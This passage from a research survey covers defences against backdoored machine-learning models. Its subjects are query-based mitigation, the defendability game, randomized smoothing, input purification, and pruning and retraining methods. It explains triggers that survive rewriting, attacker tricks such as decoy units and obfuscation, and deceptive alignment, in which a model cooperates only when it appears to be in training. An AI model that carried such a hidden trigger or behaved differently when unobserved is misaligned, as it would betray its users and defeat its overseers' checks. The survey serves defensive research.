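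The loss of precision is much worse. In the proof, errors can grow by a factor of 4(80nd²)^d, which is about 4 billion for n = 100 features and degree d = 2.

Some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the corrected answer must match the true function. Goldwasser and colleagues compare a function that is zero everywhere with the polynomial (1 − |x|²)^(d/2), which equals 1 at the centre, on a ball of radius 1. With 10,000 dimensions and d = 4, the polynomial is below 0.0001 on all but about two parts in 10²² of the ball. A model that always answers 0 therefore matches both functions almost perfectly, and querying it cannot show whether the correct value at the centre is 0 or 1.

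### Why the task must have structure

These methods cannot extend to every task. If the suspect model happens to be perfect, removing its possible backdoors amounts to learning the task with help from a source that answers every question correctly. According to a theorem Feldman published in 2009, such help does not in general make learning more efficient by more than a constant factor.

A learner without access to the source can draw a large enough random sample of labelled examples, treat it as the entire population, and answer any question about that population by looking it up in the sample. A method that works for every distribution of inputs must work for this one too, so the learner never needs the source. This argument does not apply to the constructions above because they assume uniformly spread inputs, and a finite sample is not uniformly spread over the whole domain.

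If a task has no structure, each input's label is random and unrelated to the others. A defender with k labelled examples and q queries can only store the answers in a table and guess the rest. They could fill a table of the same size without the model, using about 2(k + q) random labelled examples, so removing a backdoor is no easier than learning the task again.

Both results concern defenders who can only query the model. A defender who also has the weights, as in the next approach, might do better.

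### A game between attacker and defender

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. They describe the problem as a game about functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
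3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x* but may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which it is.

The defender has a complete description of the function they receive and can draw random inputs labelled by it. The class is defendable if a single defender strategy wins with high probability against every attacker, including those who know the strategy.

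The order of the steps matters. Suppose each function answers 1 for a single input and 0 for all others. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an f that answers 1 at the trigger and an f* that answers 1 at some other random input. In both cases, the defender would see a function with a single 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input, and could do no better than guess.

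#### Where defence is possible

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win with near certainty if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

In the winning strategy, the defender labels a batch of random inputs with the received function, uses that batch to predict the answer for the given input, and repeats this with new batches. Each batch is small enough that it probably contains no input where f and f* differ. The defender rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the function's own answer. For a VC dimension of 100 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the defender provably has at least a 99.8% chance of winning.

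This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast version exists for every class that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn. They also construct a class of random-looking functions that is easy to defend but infeasible to learn, which shows that the reverse is not true.

Decision trees are a more natural example of defence being easier than learning. When inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, the defender only has to count the branches an input follows to reach a leaf. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 30 about once in a billion. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must therefore involve a deep leaf in either the original tree or the backdoored one. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one random input in a million reaches depth 30 or more, so a random trigger is unlikely to reach that depth in the original tree. The defender therefore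 rejects an input that ends at a very deep leaf. This check requires running the tree once and no additional data.

#### Where defence fails

In the main negative result, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient strategy can defend the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which is broad enough to express any efficient computation of fixed size. They make two cryptographic assumptions, that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation does too. This kind of obfuscation rewrites programs so that if two programs behave the same way, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart.

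In the proof, the original function computes random-looking bits from a secret key. The attacker makes a version that flips the bit at the trigger, then obfuscates that version's code. The defender has all of this code but cannot tell that the output at the trigger was altered, even when given the trigger. With the original key, they could tell easily. Records of how a model was built can therefore help a defender even when the finished model is fully open to inspection.

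#### How the assumptions differ

The two groups give different powers to the attacker and the defender, so their results do not contradict each other.

| | Mitigation (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Defendability (Christiano and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the task | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the targeted input | The attacker | Chance |
| True labels | May contain noise | Match a function in the class exactly |
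| Access to the model | Queries only | Complete description |
| Labelled data | Clean examples, in some constructions | Examples labelled by the suspect function |
| Goal | An answer close to the canonical one | Deciding whether this input is the trigger |

For someone who has downloaded a model, the random trigger is the hardest of these assumptions to accept, because a real attacker can usually choose a trigger that suits the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues see a similar difficulty in deceptive alignment, the problem that motivates their work. In deceptive alignment, an AI system might learn to cooperate when there are signs that it is in training and to stop when those signs are missing. The missing signs act as the trigger, and nothing ensures that they are random, even though no attacker chose them.

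They hope for defences that examine how a model reaches its answer, as the check on decision trees does. One of their examples shows why this is difficult. A logical formula has a backdoor that only one input triggers, but even on that input, each step in the formula receives a combination of values that is common on random inputs. Checking each step separately for unusual activity would not reveal the trigger.

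### What prevents use on images and language

None of these proofs covers a modern image classifier or language model. One obstacle is that the removal proofs assume inputs are spread uniformly over a simple region, but photographs are a tiny and irregular part of all possible grids of pixels. A random point on a line through a photograph is usually a blend or visual noise, and accuracy on real photographs is weak evidence of how the model behaves there. To adapt the method, a defender would need to generate new images that each resemble typical photographs and together determine the right label for the original.

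Another problem is that nobody has shown that the correct label of a photograph is close to a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a function with a few large Fourier coefficients. Even if a linear function were adequate, the model's answers would have to be about 3 million times more precise than the answer the defender wants, because an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values.

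Language models also lack a single correct output. A median or majority vote works only if correct answers agree, and two good replies to the same request can share hardly any words. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) meet the same obstacle in a related problem, where the defender trains the model and the attacker supplies difficult inputs. Their defence for classifiers flags an input when two predictions disagree. They explain that this does not carry over directly to generative tasks, because two different answers may both be valid.

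Gluch and colleagues have one encouraging result for such tasks. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task where every fixed model with a given training budget fails, but a defender with the same budget can succeed by doing extra computation after seeing the input. Local mitigators also run after the input arrives. But the task is artificial, and the result assumes that the defender produced the model, so it does not apply to a model from an untrusted source.

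Even where the proofs apply, the benefit may be small. A company that buys a roughly linear pricing model could correct its answers, but it could often fit its own linear model with little effort. Correction has the greatest advantage over learning a new model for functions such as the logarithmic-depth decision trees above, but for those the suspect model must already be almost perfect.

Most progress since 2024 has been in attacks. In 2026, Eggen and colleagues and others published backdoor constructions for pre-trained image classifiers. There is no matching proof of removal for these classifiers, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published an extension of the removal proofs to trained deep networks. In October, Kaneko still cited the original work as the natural option for a defender who cannot obtain representative examples of the trigger.

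Goldwasser and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the STOC theory conference in June 2025, call their evidence preliminary and suggest two ways forward. Researchers could look for broader families of functions that occur in real data and still allow this kind of correction. They could also use the model's architecture and weights, which the current constructions ignore. Christiano and colleagues would like to see versions of their game in which the defender knows more about how the attacker built the function. They also leave open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, which are believed to be infeasible to learn.

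## Smoothing and purifying the input

Randomized smoothing works with image classifiers of any size and comes with a proof that a small change to an input cannot change the answer. This proof covers less than the removal proofs above because it doesn't show that the answer is right. Input purification has no such proof, but it can stop some triggers that are too large for smoothing.

### How randomized smoothing works

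Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed the standard version to protect classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. For any classifier f and input x, the smoothed classifier g gives the class that f chooses most often on noisy copies of x:

g(x) = the class c with the highest Pr[f(x + ε) = c], where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

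Every number in the input gets its own random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), σ = 0.5 is heavy noise.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates them:

1. Make n noisy copies of the input and run f on each.
2. Count the votes for each class.
3. Give the leading class if its lead is statistically clear, and otherwise give no answer.

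On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a prediction with σ = 0.25 and 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. The smoothed classifier gave no answer for 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1%.

### The certificate

The defender can also calculate how far an input could change without changing the answer. They first guess the leading class from a small sample. They then use a larger sample to find a number p that is very probably no higher than the true probability of that class. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change δ with

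‖δ‖ < R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This is the two-class form, which also works with more classes if the defender groups all the others together.

To see why it holds, suppose f chooses class A on a share p of the noisy copies of x. Adding δ to x shifts all the copies by δ. Of all classifiers with the same p, the one that loses the most votes for A has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of votes for A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below R. The proof therefore needs no assumptions about f, so it holds even if an attacker built f. Cohen and colleagues also show that no larger radius can be guaranteed, because for any larger change some classifier with the same p would give a different answer.

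The defender sees only the input that arrives, which may already contain a trigger. The certificate still applies because distance is the same in both directions. If the certificate at the triggered input has radius R and the original input lies within R, the trigger did not change the answer.

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

### Why a patch trigger falls outside the radius

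Adding a white 3 × 3 pixel patch to a black colour image changes 27 numbers (nine pixels with three colour values each) from 0 to 1. This change has a length of √27, or about 5.2, which is more than four times the radius. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, the patch covers less than 0.02% of the area.

With σ = 0.5, the defender would have to raise p to within about 10⁻²⁵ of 1 to cover the patch. Establishing this with 99.9% confidence would take about 5 × 10²⁵ noisy copies, all classified the same way. With the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9. Classifying that many copies took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on the hardware of the time.

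The alternative is to raise σ. With p = 0.99, covering the patch requires σ = 2.23, more than twice the range from black to white. The results on ImageNet show that accuracy falls well before that point.

| Radius | σ | Images correct and certified at this radius | Images correct, certified or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

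Faint triggers can also fall outside if they cover the whole image. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by one brightness level out of 255 gives a trigger with a length of about 1.5, although nobody would see the difference. But high-resolution images tolerate more noise before their content disappears, so the defender may be able to use a larger σ for them.

The accuracies in the table come from classifiers that Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images. An ordinary downloaded classifier may perform much worse under the same noise, so the user might have to fine-tune it on noisy copies of clean data first.

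### A guarantee for models built by an attacker

The 2022 theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, mentioned above, puts an exact limit on what a small trigger can do. It applies to a model h whose output is a number between −1 and 1. The defender takes the average output on noisy copies, h̃(x), instead of a vote. For any two inputs x and y,

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) · ‖x − y‖.

This bound holds for every such model, and the defender does not have to measure p for each input. Since e√2 is about 3.84, a trigger of length 0.05 can change the average by at most about 0.38 when σ = 0.5. Two outputs between −1 and 1 can never differ by more than 2, so the bound is informative only for triggers shorter than about half of σ, and the 3 × 3 patch is again far too large.

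Limiting how much the average can change does not always prevent the final decision from changing. If a bank approves applications with an average above 0, and one application averages 0.01, a very small change could still reverse the decision. Voting has a similar weakness. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker could make the vote nearly even with a change just inside the radius, so that the defender often gets no answer.

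The theorem also has a part about accuracy, and this part does need assumptions. Suppose the true function f* changes by at most L for each unit of distance, and inputs are spread uniformly over a region with d dimensions. Then

average error of h̃ ≤ average error of h + 2Lσ√d.

The true function has to be smooth because averaging blurs any sharp boundary between answers. For images, the guarantee is very weak. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has d = 3,072. With σ = 0.5, the extra error is at most 55L, so keeping it below 0.1 requires L to be below 0.0018. The distance from an all-black image to an all-white one is only 55, so the true answer could differ by at most about 0.1 between any two images.

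In practice the defender can measure accuracy on labelled examples instead. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this is safe, because the limit on a small trigger's effect holds even when the assumptions about the true function fail.

### A model that is wrong throughout a neighbourhood

In their later work on oblivious defence, Goldwasser and colleagues argue that randomized smoothing is not an effective defence against malicious backdoors, because an attacker can make the model wrong everywhere near a chosen input. This hardly changes the model's overall accuracy if few ordinary inputs fall in that area.

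Suppose a bank's model uses two features, each between 0 and 1,000, and the bank smooths it with σ = 1. Applications near (400, 400) should fail, but the attacker's model approves everything within a distance of 5 from that point. This disc covers 0.008% of all possible applications. A noisy copy of (400, 400) lands outside it about four times in a million, so the smoothed model approves the application. If the model approves all of 100,000 noisy copies, the bank obtains a certificate with a radius of about 3.8. The certificate is valid, since all applications within that distance get the same answer, but that answer is the attacker's incorrect approval.

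An attacker can defeat randomized smoothing without controlling the training. Goldwasser and colleagues cite work by Schneider and colleagues in which poisoned data defeated it even though the training was honest.

### Stability and correctness

The theorem and the objection are consistent. The theorem guarantees stability, meaning that a small change to an input has little effect on the output. But it guarantees accuracy only on average, so the model can still make a large error at a point the attacker has chosen, which is the objection. The bank's smoothed model is stable around (400, 400) and accurate on average, but still gives the wrong answer there.

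Whether smoothing helps therefore depends on how the backdoor works. In the tax-office example, the developer could sell evaders a small edit that makes any return pass, such as shortening "East" to "E" in the address. Smoothing stops this if the edit changes the numbers the model receives only slightly. It does not stop the backdoor that uses the developer's secret list, because the returns of people on the list contain no edit to cancel and the model can be wrong about every input near each of those returns. Correction by distant random queries could stop both backdoors, but only for tasks with a suitable mathematical form.

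A defender who uses smoothing can claim that no trigger below a stated length changes a certified answer, although the attacker may still have influenced that answer.

### Voting over the training data

Researchers have also applied smoothing and voting to training. These methods instead guarantee a limit on the effect of a certain number of poisoned training examples.

In partition aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020, *Deep Partition Aggregation*), the defender divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and takes a majority vote. Each example belongs to only one part, so a poisoned example can change only one model's vote. Suppose 700 models vote for class A and 300 for class B. An attacker with 199 poisoned examples could change at most 199 votes, so class A would still win by 501 to 499.

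Levine and Feizi certified at least half the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against more than 500 inserted poison images. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the number of poison images was only nine.

This certificate does not limit the trigger's size, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it covers backdoors only assuming the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines partition voting with smoothing the test input, so that one certificate covers changes to both the training data and the test input.

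Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data, so most models are trained on few or no poisoned examples. *RAB* (2020) keeps all the data but adds Gaussian noise to it. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines random samples with noise. Rose and Oprea tested this on the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, with an attacker who could alter 2% of the training images and the test image, changing each by a vector of length at most 1. Their method correctly classified and certified over 45% of test images. RAB could certify nothing useful once the attacker altered more than 0.5% of the training images, because it keeps every poisoned image and so needs much more noise to hide them all.

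The limit on length excludes many visible triggers here too. A 3 × 3 white patch on a black greyscale image has a length of 3. The method also takes a lot of computation, since Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for the MNIST data.

*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends the approach to language models by adding noise to the fine-tuning data as well as the test inputs.

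All these methods require the defender to control training. They suit an organisation that trains its own model on data from the internet and worries that some of it is poisoned.

### Purifying images

Input purification tries to destroy the trigger and then restore the rest of the input. There are two common approaches for images.

In masking and inpainting, the defender covers the regions of the image that seem to control the model's answer and has another network fill them in. This works well against a trigger patch, which occupies one small area, but much less well against a faint pattern across the whole image, because there is no single region to cover.

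In diffusion reconstruction, the defender damages the whole image, for example by blurring it. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then rebuilds a clean version. The diffusion model was trained on ordinary images, so it tends to restore ordinary content and not the trigger, but it can also change details that matter.

*SemPurify* adds guidance to the reconstruction. Before the image is blurred, a separate tagging model extracts a list of tags, such as "church" and "tower", and a more detailed numerical description. The diffusion model uses both to restore the content. The defender has to trust both models, since a backdoor in either could affect the result.

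The researchers compared these approaches on CIFAR-10 classifiers with known backdoors. One trigger was a 2 × 2 pixel patch, and another was a cartoon picture blended into the whole image at 10% strength.

| Treatment | Patch: clean accuracy | Patch: ASR | Faint cartoon: clean accuracy | Faint cartoon: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 100% | 88.3% | 99.6% |
| Masking and inpainting (BDMAE) | 87.0% | 0.7% | 87.0% | 97.0% |
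| Diffusion reconstruction (ZIP) | 82.6% | 0.9% | 77.3% | 1.2% |
| Diffusion with tags and description | 86.7% | 0.9% | 84.4% | 2.4% |

Masking almost eliminated the patch attack but had little effect on the cartoon attack. Plain diffusion stopped both but reduced accuracy by up to 11 percentage points. Guided diffusion reduced accuracy less.

Clean accuracy can fall further on other tasks. On traffic signs, the guided method reduced the average ASR over five attacks from 99.8% to 2.4%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 98.1% to 90.8%. The classifier therefore made nearly five times as many mistakes on ordinary signs, which would be hard to accept in a car.

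A defense that works on one dataset may fail on another. SampDetox, another diffusion method in the comparison, reduced the ASR of a blended noise trigger to 0.7% on CIFAR-10, but the same type of attack still had an ASR of 97.7% after treatment on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs.

Stronger purification generally removes more of the trigger but also more of the image. *ODPure* describes this as a dilemma for methods that use one fixed strength, especially when the model needs sharp edges to locate objects. The guided method showed the same trade-off in an experiment with the cartoon trigger on Imagenette. Guidance from the tags alone reduced the ASR to 0.3%, but clean accuracy was only 56.8%. Adding the detailed description raised clean accuracy to 79.4% but also raised the ASR to 6.1%.

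These tests do not cover a trigger that is an ordinary object in the scene, such as a red hat. A faithful reconstruction should keep the hat, and the tagging model might list it. An attacker who expects purification therefore has good reason to choose such a trigger.

### Purifying text

Adding Gaussian noise to a sentence makes no sense, so defenders delete or replace words instead. They have three main options.

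- **Token deletion** removes words that seem out of place. The best-known method, ONION, uses a language model to score how improbable the sentence is, then repeats this with each word left out in turn. If the sentence becomes much more natural without a certain word, ONION deletes that word.
- **Back-translation** translates the text into another language and back again, which changes much of the wording.
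- **Paraphrase** uses another language model to rewrite the text while keeping its meaning.

Token deletion works best on meaningless strings, such as "cf", that an attacker inserts into a sentence as triggers. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), the original 2021 tests of ONION, a token-deletion defense, reduced the attack success rate by over 40% on average and clean accuracy by only about 1%.

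*Patronus* (2025) reports less favourable results for ONION on nine text classification tasks. For one attack, ONION reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) on triggered inputs from 90.3% to 46.5%, but average clean accuracy also fell from 85.7% to 80.6%. Accuracy probably fell because ONION deleted unusual words that carried useful information.

Rewriting can also corrupt a request's technical requirements, as Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, their study of models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. For example, if the rewritten request no longer specifies an 8-bit counter, the resulting chip design may be useless.

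### Why some triggers survive rewriting

Rewriting an input text disables a backdoor only if the rewritten text no longer meets the trigger condition. But a good rewrite keeps the information the model needs to give a useful answer, so if the trigger is part of that information, the rewrite keeps the trigger too.

Triggers that depend on meaning can survive both token deletion and paraphrasing. One attack that Yang and colleagues tested changes "provide Verilog module" to "provide security Verilog module". The word "security" looks like part of a normal request, so token deletion is unlikely to remove it. A paraphrase might replace it with "secure" or "protected", but this could still trigger the backdoor because a model can learn to respond to the idea as well as the exact word.

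A rewrite also has to keep any date that the task depends on. If a user asks for a schedule starting on 3 March 2027, a backdoor triggered by dates after 1 January 2027 would still activate, whether the date is rewritten as "the third of March 2027" or left as it was. Removing every date would disable this backdoor, but would also make the model useless for many tasks.

Style triggers also survive, because they depend on a pattern across the whole text and no single word is out of place. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes triggers that use biblical or poetic style, and one that uses a sentence structure starting with a subordinate clause, such as "when...". In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), a trigger based on emotional style still had an ASR of at least 98% on a news dataset after ONION, while another attack's ASR fell to between 26% and 50%.

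Paraphrasing is more likely than token deletion to remove a style trigger, because it can change the whole text. But a paraphraser designed to preserve meaning may also preserve tone, especially when the tone is part of the meaning, as in an angry complaint. The defender could remove many style triggers by rewriting every input in one neutral style, though this would also remove information that some tasks need.

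Yang and colleagues try to avoid these problems by separating what a chip must do from how the user describes it. A small language model extracts the technical requirements from each request. The main model then predicts the next word twice, once from the full request and once from the extracted requirements. If the predictions differ sharply, the method gives more weight to the one based on the requirements. It uses only the model's output probabilities, unlike methods that steer internal activations. It reduced the average attack success rate from 89% to about 2% with little effect on code quality, and beat ONION, back-translation and paraphrasing by at least 10 percentage points.

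The method assumes that attackers hide triggers in words that do not affect the chip's function. Yang and colleagues give reasons to expect this, for example that a trigger in the technical requirements might rarely occur in real requests. They accept that an attacker could still use such a trigger, such as a particular combination of reset type and bit width. The approach would also be harder to apply to general conversation, where the content of a request often cannot be clearly separated from its style.

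The trigger may be outside the user's message. A date that acts as a trigger can come from the system's standing instructions, and the coding agent described earlier read its trigger in text that a tool returned. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes backdoors in long conversations where the trigger is in the model's own earlier answers. A defender who rewrites only the user's messages will miss all of these. Rewriting everything the model reads would cover them, but could corrupt file names, commands and code that must stay unchanged.

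## Pruning and retraining a classifier

A defender who has the model's weights and some clean data can delete parts of the model, train it further, or both, instead of treating every input. Researchers developed the methods below mainly for image classifiers. None comes with a proof that it removes every backdoor, and one theorem shows that further training can fail completely.

### Fine-Pruning

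Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, proposed one of the earliest removal methods, and later studies still use it as a standard of comparison. They tested it on convolutional networks, which scan an input with many small filters. A unit here means one filter and its output, and its activation is how strongly it responds. The method has four steps:

1. Run the network on clean inputs and record the average activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer.
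2. Delete the unit with the lowest average.
3. Measure accuracy on clean inputs, and repeat step 2 until accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Liu and colleagues used a limit of 4%.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

The pruning steps depend on the dormant-neuron hypothesis that a backdoor uses units that stay inactive on clean inputs. A large network usually has more units than its task needs, and training on poisoned data can turn the spare ones into trigger detectors. BadNets had already reported such units in its own network, and Liu and colleagues found them in networks that recognise faces and spoken digits.

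They tested the method on three backdoors. The face network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker had chosen. The speech network labeled each digit as the next one when a noise pattern was added. A traffic-sign network mislabeled signs that had a Post-it note on them, with no specific wrong label as the target.

Pruning had little effect at first, because the least active units did nothing on any input. After pruning removed 68% to 82% of the layer's units, the attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply while accuracy held steady. Accuracy fell only when pruning reached the units the task needed. A defender without triggered inputs cannot tell when the ASR has fallen, and so has to keep pruning until accuracy drops.

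With the 4% limit, pruning alone reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

### An attacker who expects pruning

An attacker who controls the training can keep the backdoor out of the dormant units. Liu and colleagues built an attack that does this:

1. Train a clean network.
2. Delete its dormant units.
3. Train the smaller network on poisoned data. If it is too small to learn both the task and the backdoor, restore a unit and try again.
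4. Put the other deleted units back, and lower their biases (the constants added to their inputs) so that they stay inactive on clean inputs.

The restored units serve as decoys, which a defender who prunes the least active units deletes first, with no effect. In the face network, about 84% of the units in the last convolutional layer were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, and the task and the backdoor shared the rest. By the time pruning had reduced the ASR, accuracy had fallen below 23%. In the speech network, reducing the ASR to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. In the traffic-sign network, the ASR stayed high even after pruning had damaged accuracy.

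The dormant-neuron hypothesis is therefore true of some backdoors but not all. A backdoor can also work by switching off units that are active on clean inputs, or by making a shared unit respond more strongly than usual.

### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning alone has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a backdoor in dormant units. Suppose a unit computes

h = max(0, w · a + b),

where a is the output of the previous layer, w and b are the unit's weights and bias, and the next layer multiplies h by a weight v. If the unit is inactive on an input, w · a + b is negative and h is 0. A very small change to w, b or v then has no effect on the network's answer. Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error, so if the unit is inactive on all the clean data, fine-tuning leaves it as it was.

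Combining the two steps covers both cases. If the backdoor is in dormant units, pruning removes it and fine-tuning repairs the lost accuracy. If the attacker has used decoys, pruning removes only those, but the backdoor shares its units with the ordinary task, so fine-tuning can change them. Liu and colleagues measured these success rates:

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
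|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Expects pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Expects pruning | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Expects pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign figures measure how much the trigger reduces accuracy. That attack is harder to stop because any wrong label counts as a success.

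The shared-units explanation is incomplete. It predicts that fine-tuning alone would work against the attacker who expects pruning, but fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 52% in the speech network.

The attacker in these tests also expected only pruning, not the fine-tuning that followed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker chose. An attacker might find weights from which training on clean data quickly converges with the backdoor still in place. A defender could respond by adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would destroy any backdoor, but also everything else the network had learned, so the defender would in effect be training from scratch. Fine-tuning is attractive because it is much faster. For AlexNet, an image network from 2012 that Liu and colleagues adapted for speech, fine-tuning took less than an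 hour, while the original training could take more than six days.

### Training against worst-case changes

Several later methods search for the change that damages a network most, then adjust the network to withstand it. They differ in what they change.

Wu and Wang introduced adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021). They found that deliberately harmful changes to the units of a backdoored network easily make it misclassify clean inputs, often as the attacker's target. ANP therefore looks for units that are sensitive to such changes, whereas Fine-Pruning looks for inactive ones. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The defender gives each filter a multiplier between 0 and 1, then finds the limited changes to the weights and biases that cause the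 most errors on clean data. Next, the defender adjusts the multipliers so that the network performs well both with and without those changes. After repeating these two steps, the defender deletes the filters with the lowest multipliers.

I-BAU changes the inputs. It looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of the average loss of f_θ(x + δ) ],

where the loss measures the model's errors against the correct labels. The inner search finds a single pattern δ that causes the most errors when the defender adds it to every clean image. This pattern stands in for the unknown trigger. The outer step retrains the model to give the right answers despite the pattern. The inner search is never perfect, so I-BAU also estimates how the worst pattern would shift as the weights change, and corrects the update accordingly. The defender has to choose the limit ε, which amounts to guessing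 the size of the trigger.

FT-SAM, or sharpness-aware fine-tuning, changes the weights. It solves

min over θ of [ max over small ξ of the average loss with weights θ + ξ ].

FT-SAM is based on the observation that ordinary fine-tuning barely alters a backdoored network, perhaps because the weights are stuck in a narrow valley where the error on clean data is already low. It finds the point near the current weights where the error is highest, measures which direction reduces the error there, and applies that update to the current weights. This favours broad valleys over narrow ones. It also lets large weights move further than small ones, because filters with larger weights tended to react more strongly to the trigger in the networks studied.

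### Damaging the model and repairing it

Other methods deliberately destroy part of what the network has learned and then use clean data to restore the ordinary task.

Feature-shift tuning (FST) resets the final layer, which turns the features the network has extracted into a class label. The defender gives this layer new random weights and fine-tunes the whole network. A penalty discourages the new weights ω from pointing in the same direction as the old weights ω̂:

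minimise the loss on clean data + λ (ω · ω̂),

with the length of ω fixed to match that of ω̂. The network then has to find a different way of getting from features to labels, which may break the link between the trigger and the target label.

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In a method called BCU, the teacher is the suspect model, and the student is a copy of it with some weights randomly reset, including a larger share of those in the later layers. The student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities on images without the trigger, so it is not trained to copy the backdoor, although some of the backdoor may survive in the weights that were not reset. The images need no labels and can come from a different task. An older method, neural attention distillation (NAD), uses a fine-tuned copy of the suspect model as the teacher. Dunnett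 and colleagues point out that this may not help if fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor from the teacher.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, exploit catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old skill when it learns a conflicting one. Their method, SEAM, has two stages:

1. Give each image in a small clean set a random wrong label and train the model on these labels until its accuracy collapses. Choose new wrong labels for each pass through the data.
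2. Train the model on correctly labelled clean data until its accuracy returns.

Training on the wrong labels mainly changes the later layers. The earlier layers keep most of their ability to recognise features such as edges and shapes, so the network quickly relearns its ordinary task. The retraining data contains no triggered examples that would restore the backdoor.

On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues used 0.1% as much data as the training set for forgetting and 10% as much for recovery. The ASR fell from about 100% to between 1.2% and 3.7% for two attacks on four network designs, and accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. Training a new network on the same recovery data gave only 71.8% accuracy, compared with 91.4% for SEAM, so SEAM reuses much of what the suspect model had learned.

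In tests where the recovery set was only 1% of the training data, more difficult backdoors still had higher success rates after SEAM. An attack designed to make triggered and clean inputs look alike inside the network had an ASR of about 22%. SEAM was weakest against "natural" triggers, patterns that arise in ordinary training without any attacker. These still worked on 43% to 60% of inputs, or 29% to 34% when Zhu and colleagues used recovery images that the model had never seen in training.

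Zhu and colleagues describe SEAM as suppressing a backdoor without removing every trace of it, so later training could reactivate it. They also expect SEAM to fail if the attacker gives the backdoor its own network, although a recipient who inspects the model's structure might notice the extra network.

### What large comparisons found

Dunnett and colleagues tested 16 methods under the same conditions, in 122,236 runs. They combined eight attacks, three image datasets, four network designs and three poisoning rates into 288 backdoor scenarios. The defender had 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. The baselines were Fine-Pruning and plain fine-tuning, both from 2018.

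They measured the ASR, the loss of clean accuracy, and how often the repaired model classified triggered inputs correctly. A low ASR shows only that the model no longer gives the attacker's answer. A repaired model in a car might no longer mistake a stop sign with a sticker for a speed-limit sign, but mistake it for a warning sign instead, which could still cause an accident.

Most newer methods were no clear improvement on the two baselines.

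| Type of method | Result |
|---|---|
| Pruning | None of the newer methods beat Fine-Pruning's median results. ANP and three others came close. |
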